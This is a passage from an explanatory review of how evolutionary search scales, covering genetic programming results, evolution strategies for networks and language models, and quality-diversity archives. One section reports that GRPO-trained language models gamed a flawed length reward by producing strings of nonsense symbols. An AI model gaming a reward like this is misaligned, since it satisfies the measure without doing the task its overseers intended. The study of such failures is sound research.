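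$$\frac{0.44 \times 365 \times 5}{12} \approx 67 \quad\text{(Parsytec)}, \qquad \frac{30 \times 365 \times 2}{12} \approx 1{,}825 \quad\text{(Pentium)}.$$

Results rose from 2.4 to 6 a year, a 2.5-fold gain on a machine 68 times as fast, so the number of results per petacycle fell about 27-fold. The same calculation gives 11 petacycles per result for the Transtech machine and about 1,200 for the Alpha, so results per petacycle fell with every new machine after the first success.

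The assumption of continuous running matters because twelve runs of 100 petacycles would have occupied the Pentium machine for only 40 of its roughly 730 days. Failed runs, experiments and idle time must account for most of the rest, and the share of each could easily have differed between machines.

More importantly, a result from 2002 was often a bigger achievement than one from 1996. Some of the later circuits had to behave correctly from moment to moment, whereas many earlier ones only needed the right response at each frequency. Others solved a whole family of problems at once. *Automatic Synthesis of Parameterized Topologies by Means of Genetic Programming* describes an evolved low-pass filter that works for any cut-off frequency, not just 1,000 Hz. It counts as one result, just as the seven-rung ladder does, although it could replace any number of separate designs. The 27-fold fall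 therefore probably understates progress, but there is no measure of difficulty that could be used to correct it.

### What happened to the 2010 prediction

Koza wrote at the end of his 2010 paper that if computing power kept doubling every 18 months, a run that took 80 hours would take 48 minutes ten years later and less than a minute ten years after that. He expected a growing flow of human-competitive results, and more impressive ones.

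Koza does not seem to have published a later count. The 2010 paper is the newest of his articles in the Genetic Programming Bibliography. The best substitute is an annual contest he sponsors, the Human-Competitive Awards or "Humies", which is open to every kind of evolutionary search. *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* lists 16 entries for 2024, 15 for 2025 and 9 for 2026. Entries did not grow over those years, but this is weak evidence that results aren't growing, since many researchers with a suitable result may never enter.

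The organisers also raised the standard in 2026, when they replaced the eight criteria with four. A result qualifies if it is patentable today, appears in a peer-reviewed journal as new science, beats the latest human solution to a hard problem, or wins a contest involving people. Matching an old patent no longer counts, which would have disqualified many early successes unless they met another criterion. *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, an earlier summary of the field, counted 36 human-competitive results, 20 of which duplicated existing patents.

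The 2025 winners relied less on genetic programming alone than Koza's forecast might suggest. SIGEvolution's *Volume 18, Issue 3* (2025), a newsletter for researchers in the field, describes all four. The gold medallists converted 169 pandemic-policy models, most of them built by human experts, into neural networks, then recombined and refined them. The silver winner used language models to write the variants. One bronze winner evolved electrode currents for hearing implants, and the other combined evolutionary search with deep generative models to find crystals for medicines. The organisers classify only the crystal work as genetic programming. Mixed methods have become common enough that GECCO's *Humies*, the call for the 2027 contest, includes a rule under which judges assess the evolutionary part of any entry that owes most of its quality to other deep learning methods.

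The 2026 gold medal went to work much closer to what Koza had in mind. In *AutoNumerics-Zero*, Real, Rossini and colleagues (2023) used genetic programming to find short programs for functions such as $2^x$, which computers can only approximate with basic arithmetic. The search started from empty programs and used no language model or training data. Mutations inserted, deleted or rewired operations at random, and an inner search adjusted the constants. Selection favoured programs that were both accurate and short, which limited bloat.

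The best program for $2^x$ uses ten operations. With $u = x + c_3/x$, it computes

$$2^x \approx \left(\frac{c_4}{u + c_1/u + c_2} - c_5\right)^{8}$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1, and a standard technique extends it to all other numbers. Three successive squarings produce the eighth power, so the other seven operations only have to approximate $2^{x/8}$, a much flatter function. The program also computes $u$ once and uses it twice. Real and colleagues proved that its relative error is always below $5.4 \times 10^{-15}$, which makes it accurate to 14 significant figures. Real and colleagues (2026) put the improvement over earlier approximations of the same size at more than six orders of magnitude and entered the result as one that beats the best human solution to a long-standing problem.

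Real and colleagues generally ran their searches on 100 to 10,000 processes for one to four days. If each process kept one core busy at 2.5 billion cycles per second, the searches would have used between about 20 and 8,600 petacycles. Even the largest would then have used only about ten times as many cycles as Koza's 29-day run. A modern core does more work per cycle, but the comparison still suggests that the method and choice of problem mattered a great deal. Results were worse when Real and colleagues replaced selection with random search, so processing power alone was not enough.

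The task also suited evolution unusually well because the evaluator could calculate correct answers to any precision needed. Koza had predicted the best results for problems with a clear objective and good simulators. However, a conventional technique did better at high accuracy for the error function, which is important in statistics. Real and colleagues also know of no case in which anyone has discovered a new physical law through symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data.

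Conventional genetic programming did far worse than the best language-model system on a test of recovering formulas from data. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) compares PySR, a widely used genetic programming system, with four systems driven by language models on twelve problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. PySR produced a sufficiently accurate formula for one problem, the weakest of the other systems for three, and the best for all twelve. Each method had only one attempt per problem, and PySR ran with settings from an earlier study rather than a matched compute budget. The gap between PySR and the best system is too wide to be due to luck, but the test doesn't show how much a longer PySR run would narrow it.

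## Neural networks evolved by genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

Evolved formulas and circuits grow by gaining parts, but a neural network usually keeps the same parts throughout training, and its behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. In 2017, two groups evolved networks that played video games and controlled simulated robots. Some of these networks had more than four million weights, although many researchers had assumed that random changes could never find good values for millions of weights at once. Since 2025, others have applied similar methods to language models with billions of weights.

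### How each method changes the weights

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a very simple genetic algorithm. It begins with 1,000 networks with random weights. Each one plays a complete game, and its fitness is the final score. The highest scorers become parents. To make a child, the computer picks a parent at random, copies all of its weights $\theta$, and adds a small random number to each:

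$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, one per weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the mutation. Each new generation consists of 999 children and an unchanged copy of the best network. Because one lucky game could give a network the top score, the top ten each play 30 more games before the best is chosen. The algorithm does not use recombination.

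An evolution strategy, by contrast, keeps a single network and moves its weights towards the perturbations that scored well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, scored $n$ copies at each step and used a variant of the update given earlier. With $\sigma$ again setting the size of the perturbations and $F_i$ standing for the score of copy $i$, it is

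$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Suppose a network has two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. One copy receives the perturbation (1, −0.5) and scores 12. Another receives the opposite perturbation, (−1, 0.5), and scores 8. The weighted sum is $12 \times (1, -0.5) + 8 \times (-1, 0.5) = (4, -2)$. Dividing by $n\sigma = 0.2$ gives (20, −10). With a step size of $\alpha = 0.001$, the weights become 0.52 and −0.21, slightly closer to those of the better copy.

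With many copies, the sum points roughly in the direction that most quickly raises the average score of nearby networks. Such and colleagues therefore call evolution strategies a gradient-based method, even though it estimates the gradient from scores alone. Their genetic algorithm does not estimate a gradient. A child keeps its whole mutation, so it can land beyond a region of poor scores that would stop a method taking small averaged steps.

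### More processors, same search

Evolution strategies suit large clusters because the processors exchange very little data. Every processor has the random seeds of all the others and can regenerate their perturbations, so each needs to send only its score. In an ordinary gradient method, processors have to exchange a number for every weight.

Salimans and colleagues used this trick to train a simulated humanoid to walk. Reaching a score of 6,000 took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores and about 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Eighty times as many cores made the search about 66 times as fast. The total computation was about the same, at roughly 200 core-hours on the single machine and 240 on the cluster.

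They also trained networks on 51 Atari games for a billion frames each, which took about an hour per game on 720 cores. They compared the scores with published results for A3C, a reinforcement learning method, after one day of training that used about as much computation. Evolution strategies scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. Evolution strategies used about three times as many frames as A3C but needed less computation per frame because they don't calculate a gradient.

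### Genetic algorithms and random search on Atari

Such and colleagues ran their genetic algorithm on 13 of these games, first for a billion frames and then for six billion. Scores from six of the games show how much the results varied. DQN is another reinforcement learning method.

| Game | Random search | Genetic algorithm, 1 billion frames | Genetic algorithm, 6 billion | Evolution strategy | DQN | A3C |
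|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 4,536 | 6,220 | 370 | 797 | 191 |
| Venture | 488 | 969 | 1,422 | 760 | 163 | 23 |
| Kangaroo | 1,099 | 3,790 | 11,254 | 11,200 | 7,259 | 94 |
| Zaxxon | 2,538 | 6,180 | 7,864 | 6,380 | 5,363 | 24,622 |
| Atlantis | 26,371 | 76,273 | 129,167 | 1,267,410 | 279,987 | 911,091 |
| Seaquest | 503 | 798 | 850 | 1,390 | 5,861 | 2,355 |

After a billion frames, the genetic algorithm beat each of the other three trained methods on six of the 13 games. DQN was trained on only 200 million frames but used about five times as much computation. It took seven to ten days, while the genetic algorithm took four hours on a desktop computer.

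The longer runs raised the score in all 13 games. Six times as many frames gave a median gain of about 40 per cent, excluding Skiing, where scores are negative. Most of the curves were still rising at the end. But each reported score is that of the best network from any generation, so a longer run was unlikely to score lower, and two budgets are too few to show the shape of a curve.

Random search, which samples networks with random weights and keeps the best (best-of-N sampling), did surprisingly well. It beat DQN on three games, evolution strategies on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo and then enters it, random search took under an hour to find a network that did this twice and scored 3,620. Some of these games were evidently easier than the scores of well-known methods had suggested, so beating those methods is only modest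 evidence for the power of evolution.

Comparing the genetic algorithm with random search is more informative, since both used about the same amount of computation. Inheritance roughly quadrupled the score in Frostbite but raised it only from 649 to 714 in Assault. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the 13 games.

The genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies to learn humanoid walking and ended slightly worse. It also failed in a maze where the reward depended on straight-line distance to the goal, because networks that greedily moved closer ended up in a dead end. A version that ignored the reward and favoured networks that explored new places did reach the goal. Running the failed search for longer would probably have produced more networks in the same dead end.

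### What a larger population can buy

Extra processors finished the same search sooner in the humanoid experiment, while extra evaluations led to a better result in the longer Atari runs. A larger population can bring either benefit, but the computer scientist Olivier Teytaud and co-authors proved a limit for searches that only compare candidates and ignore the size of the differences. Beyond a certain population size, their rate of convergence can grow only with the logarithm of the population.

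The limit comes from counting the places a search can reach. If each generation reveals only which of $\lambda$ candidates is best, it has $\lambda$ possible outcomes. For any given sequence of random numbers, the search can therefore end in at most $\lambda^t$ places after $t$ generations. Locating an optimum to one part in 1,000 along each of ten dimensions requires $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ reachable places, so $\lambda^t$ must be at least $10^{30}$, which gives $t \ge 30/\log_{10}\lambda$.

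| Population | Fewest possible generations | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 |
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 5,000,000 |

A population 100,000 times as large cuts the minimum number of generations by a factor of six but raises the number of evaluations almost 17,000-fold.

A search gets more information from each generation if it uses the full ranking of its candidates. The limit on its gains then grows roughly in proportion to population size, as long as the population is smaller than about the number of dimensions. In larger populations, the limit again grows only logarithmically, because most conceivable rankings cannot occur on a smooth problem.

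Salimans and colleagues replaced scores with ranks, so the limit applies to their method. But a network with millions of weights has far more dimensions than their populations had members, which leaves room for large gains from larger populations. The possible gains are smaller if only a few directions affect the score, and Salimans and colleagues argue that the effective number of dimensions can be far below the number of weights. The limit also applies only to how fast a search approaches an optimum, so a larger population might still find a better optimum.

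Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedups*, measured both kinds of scaling for 16 established algorithms on graphics processors (GPUs). For a million evaluations, CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which parameters to vary together, ran about 31 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor. NSGA-III, which chooses survivors with an elaborate sorting procedure, ran only 1.1 times as fast.

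More evaluations did not always improve the results. Yu and colleagues varied the population from 16 to 8,192 while keeping the number of generations at 100, so the largest populations used 512 times as many evaluations as the smallest. Some algorithms improved markedly, but two genetic algorithms gained only modestly overall, and differential evolution stagnated or became slightly worse on one simple test function.

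In ten-minute runs that evolved networks to control simulated robots, CMA-ES gained most from larger populations and the genetic algorithms gained little. Yu and colleagues attribute this to CMA-ES using the extra samples to learn which changes work together, whereas a genetic algorithm with fixed mutation rules mostly repeats similar variations. Larger populations also kept the GPU busier, so each run completed more evaluations, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

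### Language models with billions of weights

Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to fine-tune seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and populations of 30 were enough. They trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. They compared the results with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. With the same number of training evaluations, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points under evolution strategies and 21.4 under GRPO.

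The later paper *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same evolution code on two small models and four mathematical tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases. On Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, evolution strategies reached 16.8 per cent in Qiu and colleagues' experiments and 15.2 per cent in Abdi and colleagues', but GRPO reached at most 14.5 per cent in the first and 37.6 per cent in the second. The two groups' results therefore seem to differ mostly because of how well each group got GRPO to work.

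Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that evolution strategies and GRPO performed similarly on a model with 4 billion weights. After 300 steps, evolution strategies led on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. After 100 steps, evolution strategies were almost seven points behind GRPO on chemistry questions.

Surprisingly, 30 random perturbations can guide updates to billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues suspect this works because a trained language model needs to change in relatively few directions to learn a new task. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, which tests populations from 2 to 1,048,576, shows that training from scratch is different.

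Populations that large require perturbations that take less computation. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, and an ordinary evolution strategy draws a random number for every entry in every copy. The paper's method, EGGROLL, can instead multiply a column of 4,096 random numbers by a row of 4,096, so 8,192 numbers determine the whole perturbation. All copies share the main calculation, and each adds a correction that takes little computation. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights.

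In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) use a simplified model to calculate that the shortcut adds only 0.098 per cent to the random error of the update at this matrix size. They also replaced EGGROLL's pair of mirrored evaluations with a single one. With equal running time, this change improved results in 11 of 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion weights.

EGGROLL also trained a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. With the largest population, the error was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by basic gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, but the run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two models also had different designs, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. It does show a large population getting more out of a fixed amount of data, which would be useful when data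 is scarcer than computing power. The paper's acknowledgements credit Andreas Kirsch with noticing a log-linear relationship between error and the number of operations, which would mean that each doubling of operations reduces error by the same amount.

EGGROLL did better against gradient methods in fine-tuning. On Countdown, it brought an RWKV-7 model with 1.5 billion weights to 35 per cent, while GRPO reached 23 per cent with the same hardware and time. RWKV-7 suits EGGROLL because it needs little memory per answer. A GPU could generate 1,024 answers at once under EGGROLL but only 64 under GRPO. On Qwen models, which use the more common Transformer design, the two methods performed about equally. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest from 7 to 33 per cent, but GRPO needed too much memory for a comparison.

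### Forgetting and score exploitation

Evolution strategies can damage skills that the fitness score doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues used them to train a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. After about 200 steps, more compute barely raised Countdown accuracy, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when the model was trained with GRPO instead.

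Hoy and colleagues found more mixed results after training on four tasks in turn. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 per cent under GRPO. Scores on an instruction-following test rose 2.2 points under evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points under GRPO.

Their explanation starts with the many directions in which the weights can move without affecting the trained task. Selection provides no guidance there, so random perturbations accumulate like the steps of a random walk. If $d$ is the number of weights, $T$ the number of steps and $N$ the population, the squared distance travelled grows as

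$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 \propto \frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}.$$

The measured drift closely fitted this formula, which implies that longer runs drift further and larger populations drift less. After the first task, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had. Closing that gap through population size alone would take about $87^2$ times as many copies, or roughly 230,000 per step instead of 30. If the drift causes the forgetting, a larger population could preserve old skills even when it doesn't improve results on the new task.

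The evidence on score exploitation favours evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for giving answers as short as the shortest correct one. The reward compared only lengths, so any three characters would earn the full reward if the correct answer was "Red". Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies earned similar rewards without a penalty, and Qiu and colleagues saw no nonsense in their answers.

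They suggest that an evolution strategy needs a high average score across a whole neighbourhood of networks, and that few networks close to a cheating one will also cheat successfully. This is plausible, but the evidence is four runs per setting on one model. The reward was still flawed, and averaging would not prevent cheating if a broad region of networks exploited the flaw.

### Evolving activity instead of weights

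One way to avoid searching over a huge number of weights is to evolve something smaller. In *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, Vegesna and Dahal (2025) used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. For each photograph, they evolved the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, until the network gave the correct label. They then used gradient descent to train a deeper network to produce those activations from the photographs.

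The error of the evolved activations fell with both larger populations and more generations. But the search used the correct label of every image, so the falling error shows only that it got better at finding activations that lead to a known answer. Accuracy on images outside the training set is a stronger test, and it also rose with population size and number of generations before levelling off. The trained network reached 61.6 per cent on test images, compared with 62.3 per cent for ordinary gradient descent. When both methods also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, their accuracies rose to 69.2 and 71.8 per cent respectively, which widened the gap.

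## Quality-diversity search and the limits of a fixed archive

In the maze described above, a genetic algorithm that rewarded closeness to the goal kept producing networks that got stuck in a dead end. Quality-diversity search is meant to avoid such traps by storing many different candidates and breeding from all of them. But most versions store them in an archive with a fixed number of places, which limits what a long run can achieve and how well researchers can measure its progress.

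### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, illustrate the steps of MAP-Elites with a search for fast robots.

1. The user chooses a fitness score, here speed, and some measures on which the robots should vary, such as height, weight and energy used per metre.
2. The user divides the range of each measure into intervals. Ten intervals for each of three measures give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells.
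3. The computer generates some random robots, tests them in a simulator, and puts each one in the cell that matches its measures. If several belong in the same cell, only the fastest stays.
4. The computer picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the robot in it.
5. It tests the copy and finds the matching cell. The copy takes the place if the cell is empty or the occupant is slower. Otherwise the computer discards it.
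6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

Robots compete only within their own cell. A heavy robot stays in the archive if it is the fastest in its cell, even if every light robot is faster. Its descendants may land in other cells. Archives also supply the parents in AlphaEvolve and in some coding agents that rewrite themselves.

### Two measures of progress and their ceilings

Coverage is the percentage of cells that contain a candidate. QD-score is the total fitness of all the candidates in the archive. Researchers usually keep fitness from going below zero, so that filling a cell never lowers the total. If the archive has $M$ cells, of which $m$ are filled, and no candidate can have a fitness above $f_{\max}$, then

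$$\text{QD-score} = f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m \le M f_{\max}.$$

Suppose that fitness in the 1,000-cell robot archive runs from 0 to 1. A long search might go like this (the numbers are invented):

| Evaluations | Cells filled | Average fitness | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.40 | 20% | 80 |
| 10,000 | 700 | 0.60 | 70% | 420 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 100% | 800 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.98 | 100% | 980 |
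| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.998 | 100% | 998 |

Coverage stops rising at 100,000 evaluations, and QD-score hardly changes after a million. The last tenfold increase in compute could have added at most 20 points, however good the method.

Even after coverage stops rising, the search may still be producing robots with unfamiliar shapes or gaits, but the computer discards any that land in an occupied cell and are no faster than the robot already there. If the user split every cell into ten, the same 1,000 robots would fill only a tenth of the 10,000 new cells, and coverage could start rising again.

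Coverage can also level off below 100 per cent. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may stay empty because the search has failed to find a suitable robot or because no such robot is physically possible. If 300 of the 1,000 cells are physically impossible to fill, coverage can't exceed 70 per cent. A user who doesn't know how many cells are impossible to fill can't tell whether the search has finished.

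Archives do fill up in practice. *Scaling Policy Gradient Quality-Diversity with Massive Parallelization via Behavioral Variations* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2025) reports 100 per cent coverage for its method, ASCII-ME, on tasks in which simulated robots had to reach as many different places as possible. Once the archive was full, more compute could only raise the fitness of the robots in it.

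### How stored variety helps a search escape a trap

A search that keeps only the top-scoring robots in a maze discards any robot that turns away from the goal to get around a wall. An archive organized by position keeps that robot in its own cell, so its descendants can go further.

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed, goes further and ignores fitness altogether. It rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, measured novelty as the average distance from a candidate's behaviour $b$ to the ten most similar behaviours in a record of past candidates:

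$$\text{novelty} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\lVert b - b_j\rVert.$$

One study combined MAP-Elites with an evolution strategy and tested three versions on a four-legged robot in a maze. All three kept an archive. The version that bred from the fittest cells and aimed only for fitness stayed stuck in a dead end. The other two, which aimed for novelty all or half of the time, escaped. An archive is therefore not enough if the search ignores the unusual candidates in it.

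Searching only for novelty can fail too. Colas and colleagues also placed a humanoid robot in front of a U-shaped wall in an open space, where it could keep finding new places without making useful progress. The novelty-only version did poorly, while the version that alternated between novelty and fitness got around the wall and scored well.

Variety can even improve the best result. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". They assigned networks to cells by connection cost and by how far each network divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than a search that selected for fitness alone. They also traced the ancestry of four successful networks and found that the lineages had passed through many regions of the archive. They describe these data as preliminary, but the result fits the idea that a candidate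 in one cell can be a stepping stone to a better one in another.

### Scaling to deep networks

Colas and colleagues used networks with about 100,000 weights, far more than earlier quality-diversity studies had used. They wanted an archive of walking styles that a four-legged robot could fall back on after damage. The archive had 10,000 cells, defined by how much of the time each foot touched the ground.

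Ordinary MAP-Elites changes a network at random and tests the result. The new method instead improved a stored network for ten generations with an evolution strategy, testing 10,000 perturbed copies in each. After each generation, the updated network was tested 30 times and became a candidate for the archive. With the trials used in one generation, ordinary MAP-Elites could test up to 334 new networks 30 times each.

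Ordinary MAP-Elites filled orders of magnitude more cells, but its archive was almost useless. When the researchers disabled a joint or a whole leg, the best robots in that archive scored about 1,000 points, roughly what a robot earned by standing still. The two versions of the new method that optimized for fitness at least half the time found robots that could walk in every damage test. An archive with high coverage can therefore be full of bad candidates, and making it larger doesn't make up for a poor source of variants.

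### Very large batches

MAP-Elites can produce many children before it updates the archive, so a graphics processor can test them at the same time. But none of those children can become a parent until the next update.

In *Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism*, Lim, Grillotti and colleagues (2022) tested how large batches could grow before having fewer rounds of variation affected the results. They varied the batch size from 256 to 131,072, with a fixed budget of 5 million evaluations for each of four robot tasks and 20 million for two mathematical test functions. On the robot tasks, the smallest batches allowed 19,532 rounds and the largest only 39. The differences in final QD-score were not statistically significant.

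With batches of 65,536, a million evaluations took 69 seconds on one GPU. The two Python programs that Lim and colleagues compared it with took 6,509 and 7,234 seconds on 32 CPU cores, and a faster C++ program took 1,243 seconds. These programs also used different physics simulators, so larger batches account for only part of the speedup.

Larger batches tended to need more evaluations to reach a given score, and the gap closed only by the end of the run. The final scores may therefore be equal partly because the searches reached the same plateau, and larger batches could have scored lower with a smaller evaluation budget. The size of the archive probably also helped the larger batches keep up. A batch of 131,072 gives each member of a full 10,000-cell archive about 13 children on average, so even 39 rounds involve a lot of selection.

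The result does not hold for every quality-diversity method. Mitsides and colleagues found that, with a million evaluations, the QD-scores of MAP-Elites and ASCII-ME varied by only 2 to 3 per cent across batch sizes. Two methods that also trained a neural network to predict rewards generally got worse with larger batches, because the network had fewer rounds to learn from. One method based on evolution strategies improved with larger batches.

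### Why more measures need more cells

A grid with $n$ intervals for each of $d$ measures has $n^d$ cells. Ten intervals give 100 cells for two measures, but 10 billion for ten. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* (2016), Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret replaced the grid with a centroidal archive, whose number of cells the user chooses. The computer scatters random points over the space of possible measure values, groups them into clusters, and uses the centre of each cluster as the centre of a cell. Each candidate goes into the cell with the nearest centre.

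Vassiliades and colleagues compared the two kinds of archive on a robot in a maze. They recorded the robot's position at one or more points along its path, and each position counted as two measures. Every run had 200,000 evaluations, and the centroidal archive always had 5,000 cells.

| Measures | Cells in grid | Grid cells filled | Centroidal cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 73% |
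| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 50 | too many to store | – | 38% |
| 1,000 | too many to store | – | 36% |

Just listing the grid's cells for 50 measures, with only two intervals each, would have taken 4,096 terabytes of memory. The grid's coverage fell from 9 to 0.5 per cent because the number of cells grew almost 18-fold while the number of stored robots stayed at roughly 5,000.

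Adding cells raises the maximum possible coverage and QD-score but weakens selection, because the algorithm picks parents at random from a larger collection, so the best ones reproduce less often. On a six-legged robot with 12 measures, a grid of 531,441 cells produced a top walking speed of 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.45 for a centroidal archive of 10,000 cells. Someone with more compute therefore can't expect better candidates just from enlarging the archive.

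Centroidal archives have a fixed number of cells, so each cell becomes wider as measures are added. If 10,000 equal cubes fill the space, each spans 1 per cent of a measure's range when there are two measures, 40 per cent when there are ten, and 83 per cent when there are fifty. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, explain that a child must then differ greatly from its parent to reach a new cell. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) still lists searching within such large cells as an unsolved problem.

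### How far current methods scale

In *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how wide cells stall CMA-MAE, a leading method that combines MAP-Elites with an evolution strategy. CMA-MAE gives each cell a "discount" that rises as the search explores it, and favours candidates whose fitness exceeds the discount by the widest margin, which steers the search towards unexplored cells. But if nearly all the new candidates fall in the same few cells, they have the same discounts, so the discounts don't indicate which candidates lie closest to unexplored territory.

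Discount Model Search trains a neural network to predict a smooth discount, so candidates in the same cell can have different discounts. The table gives coverage on a benchmark that concentrates most candidates in the centre of the measure space.

| Measures | Discount Model Search | CMA-MAE | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 89% | 7% | 2% |
| 20 | 96% | 9% | 36% |
| 50 | 87% | 24% | 41% |

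With ten measures, CMA-MAE left 93 per cent of the cells empty, although another method could fill most of them. It plateaued because of the way it searched, not because it had reached the archive's limit. Coverage doesn't fall steadily as the number of measures rises, so that number alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

Discount Model Search struggled on a more realistic task, generating a picture of a hiker to suit each of 10,000 landscape photographs. Each image consists of 196,608 numbers, all used as measures. The method filled only 377 cells, just under 4 per cent. Two versions of MAP-Elites filled more, but they did so by pushing the image generator far outside its training range, and the large penalties for this made their QD-scores negative.

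Hedayatian and Nikolaidis do away with cells. Their method, SQUAD, adjusts a fixed number $N$ of candidates to maximise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_n - \sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right).$$

The first sum rewards fitness. The second penalises pairs of candidates with similar behaviour, especially if both are fit, and $\gamma$ sets how far apart they need to be. On a benchmark with four measures, two methods with 10,000-cell archives did slightly better than SQUAD. With 16 measures, SQUAD had the best average, although its lead in QD-score over one of those methods was not statistically significant. On an image task with seven measures, its QD-score was 2,550, compared with 390 for the best alternative. But SQUAD relies on gradients, which describe how small changes in a candidate affect its fitness and measures, and many simulators can't supply them.

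*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Faldor and colleagues, 2025) removes the grid without requiring gradients. The algorithm favours candidates that outperform their neighbours or differ from fitter ones, then keeps the top $N$. The user doesn't have to guess the range of each measure in advance, and the algorithm reserves no memory for cells that no candidate can fill. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report better results than existing methods on standard benchmarks. However, the algorithm did far worse than SQUAD on Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's image tasks, even with gradients added.

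Neither approach removes the limit. If fitness can't exceed 1, SQUAD's objective can't exceed $N$, and Dominated Novelty Search also has only $N$ places. More compute can improve and spread out those $N$ candidates, but the collection can't grow past $N$ unless someone raises it. POET, an open-ended system, instead generates new environments along with agents to solve them.

### Who chooses the measures

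In MAP-Elites, the user chooses which differences between solutions the archive preserves. If robots in a maze are distinguished only by where they finish, two that reach the same spot by different routes compete for one cell, and the archive loses one of the routes. Recording more of the path preserves both, but the user then needs to know which paths are possible. Vassiliades and colleagues had to account for the robot's top speed when placing their cells, because otherwise many cells would have represented paths that no robot could follow.

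A method called AURORA learns its measures from data. It alternates between searching for new behaviours and training an encoder, a program that compresses the robots' sensor readings into a few numbers that serve as the measures (*Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, 2022). Training the encoder changes the measures, so after each round AURORA empties the archive and tries to put every candidate back in its new position (*Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*, 2025). *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that learned measures led to only a very small loss in performance compared with MAP-Elites using hand-chosen ones.

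The designer still chooses the fitness score and the data AURORA learns from. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) notes that performance depends on the sensor data, which might cover all of a robot's joints or only its feet. An encoder given only foot-contact readings can separate different gaits but may miss differences in where the robots go. Tjanaka and colleagues let the user supply example images instead of defining measures, but the user must then choose the images and how to compare them.

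## Artificial worlds meant to evolve without end

A fixed archive eventually runs out of room for anything new. Open-ended search needs new problems as well as new solutions, and in nature living things create many of those problems for one another. Since the early 1990s, researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in computers, have tried to create worlds where this happens. Several produced surprises for a while and then stopped producing them. Researchers disagree about whether these worlds needed more compute or a different design.

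### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray introduced Tierra in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* in 1991. Tierra is a block of computer memory full of programs that copy themselves. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray compares processor time to energy and memory to living space.

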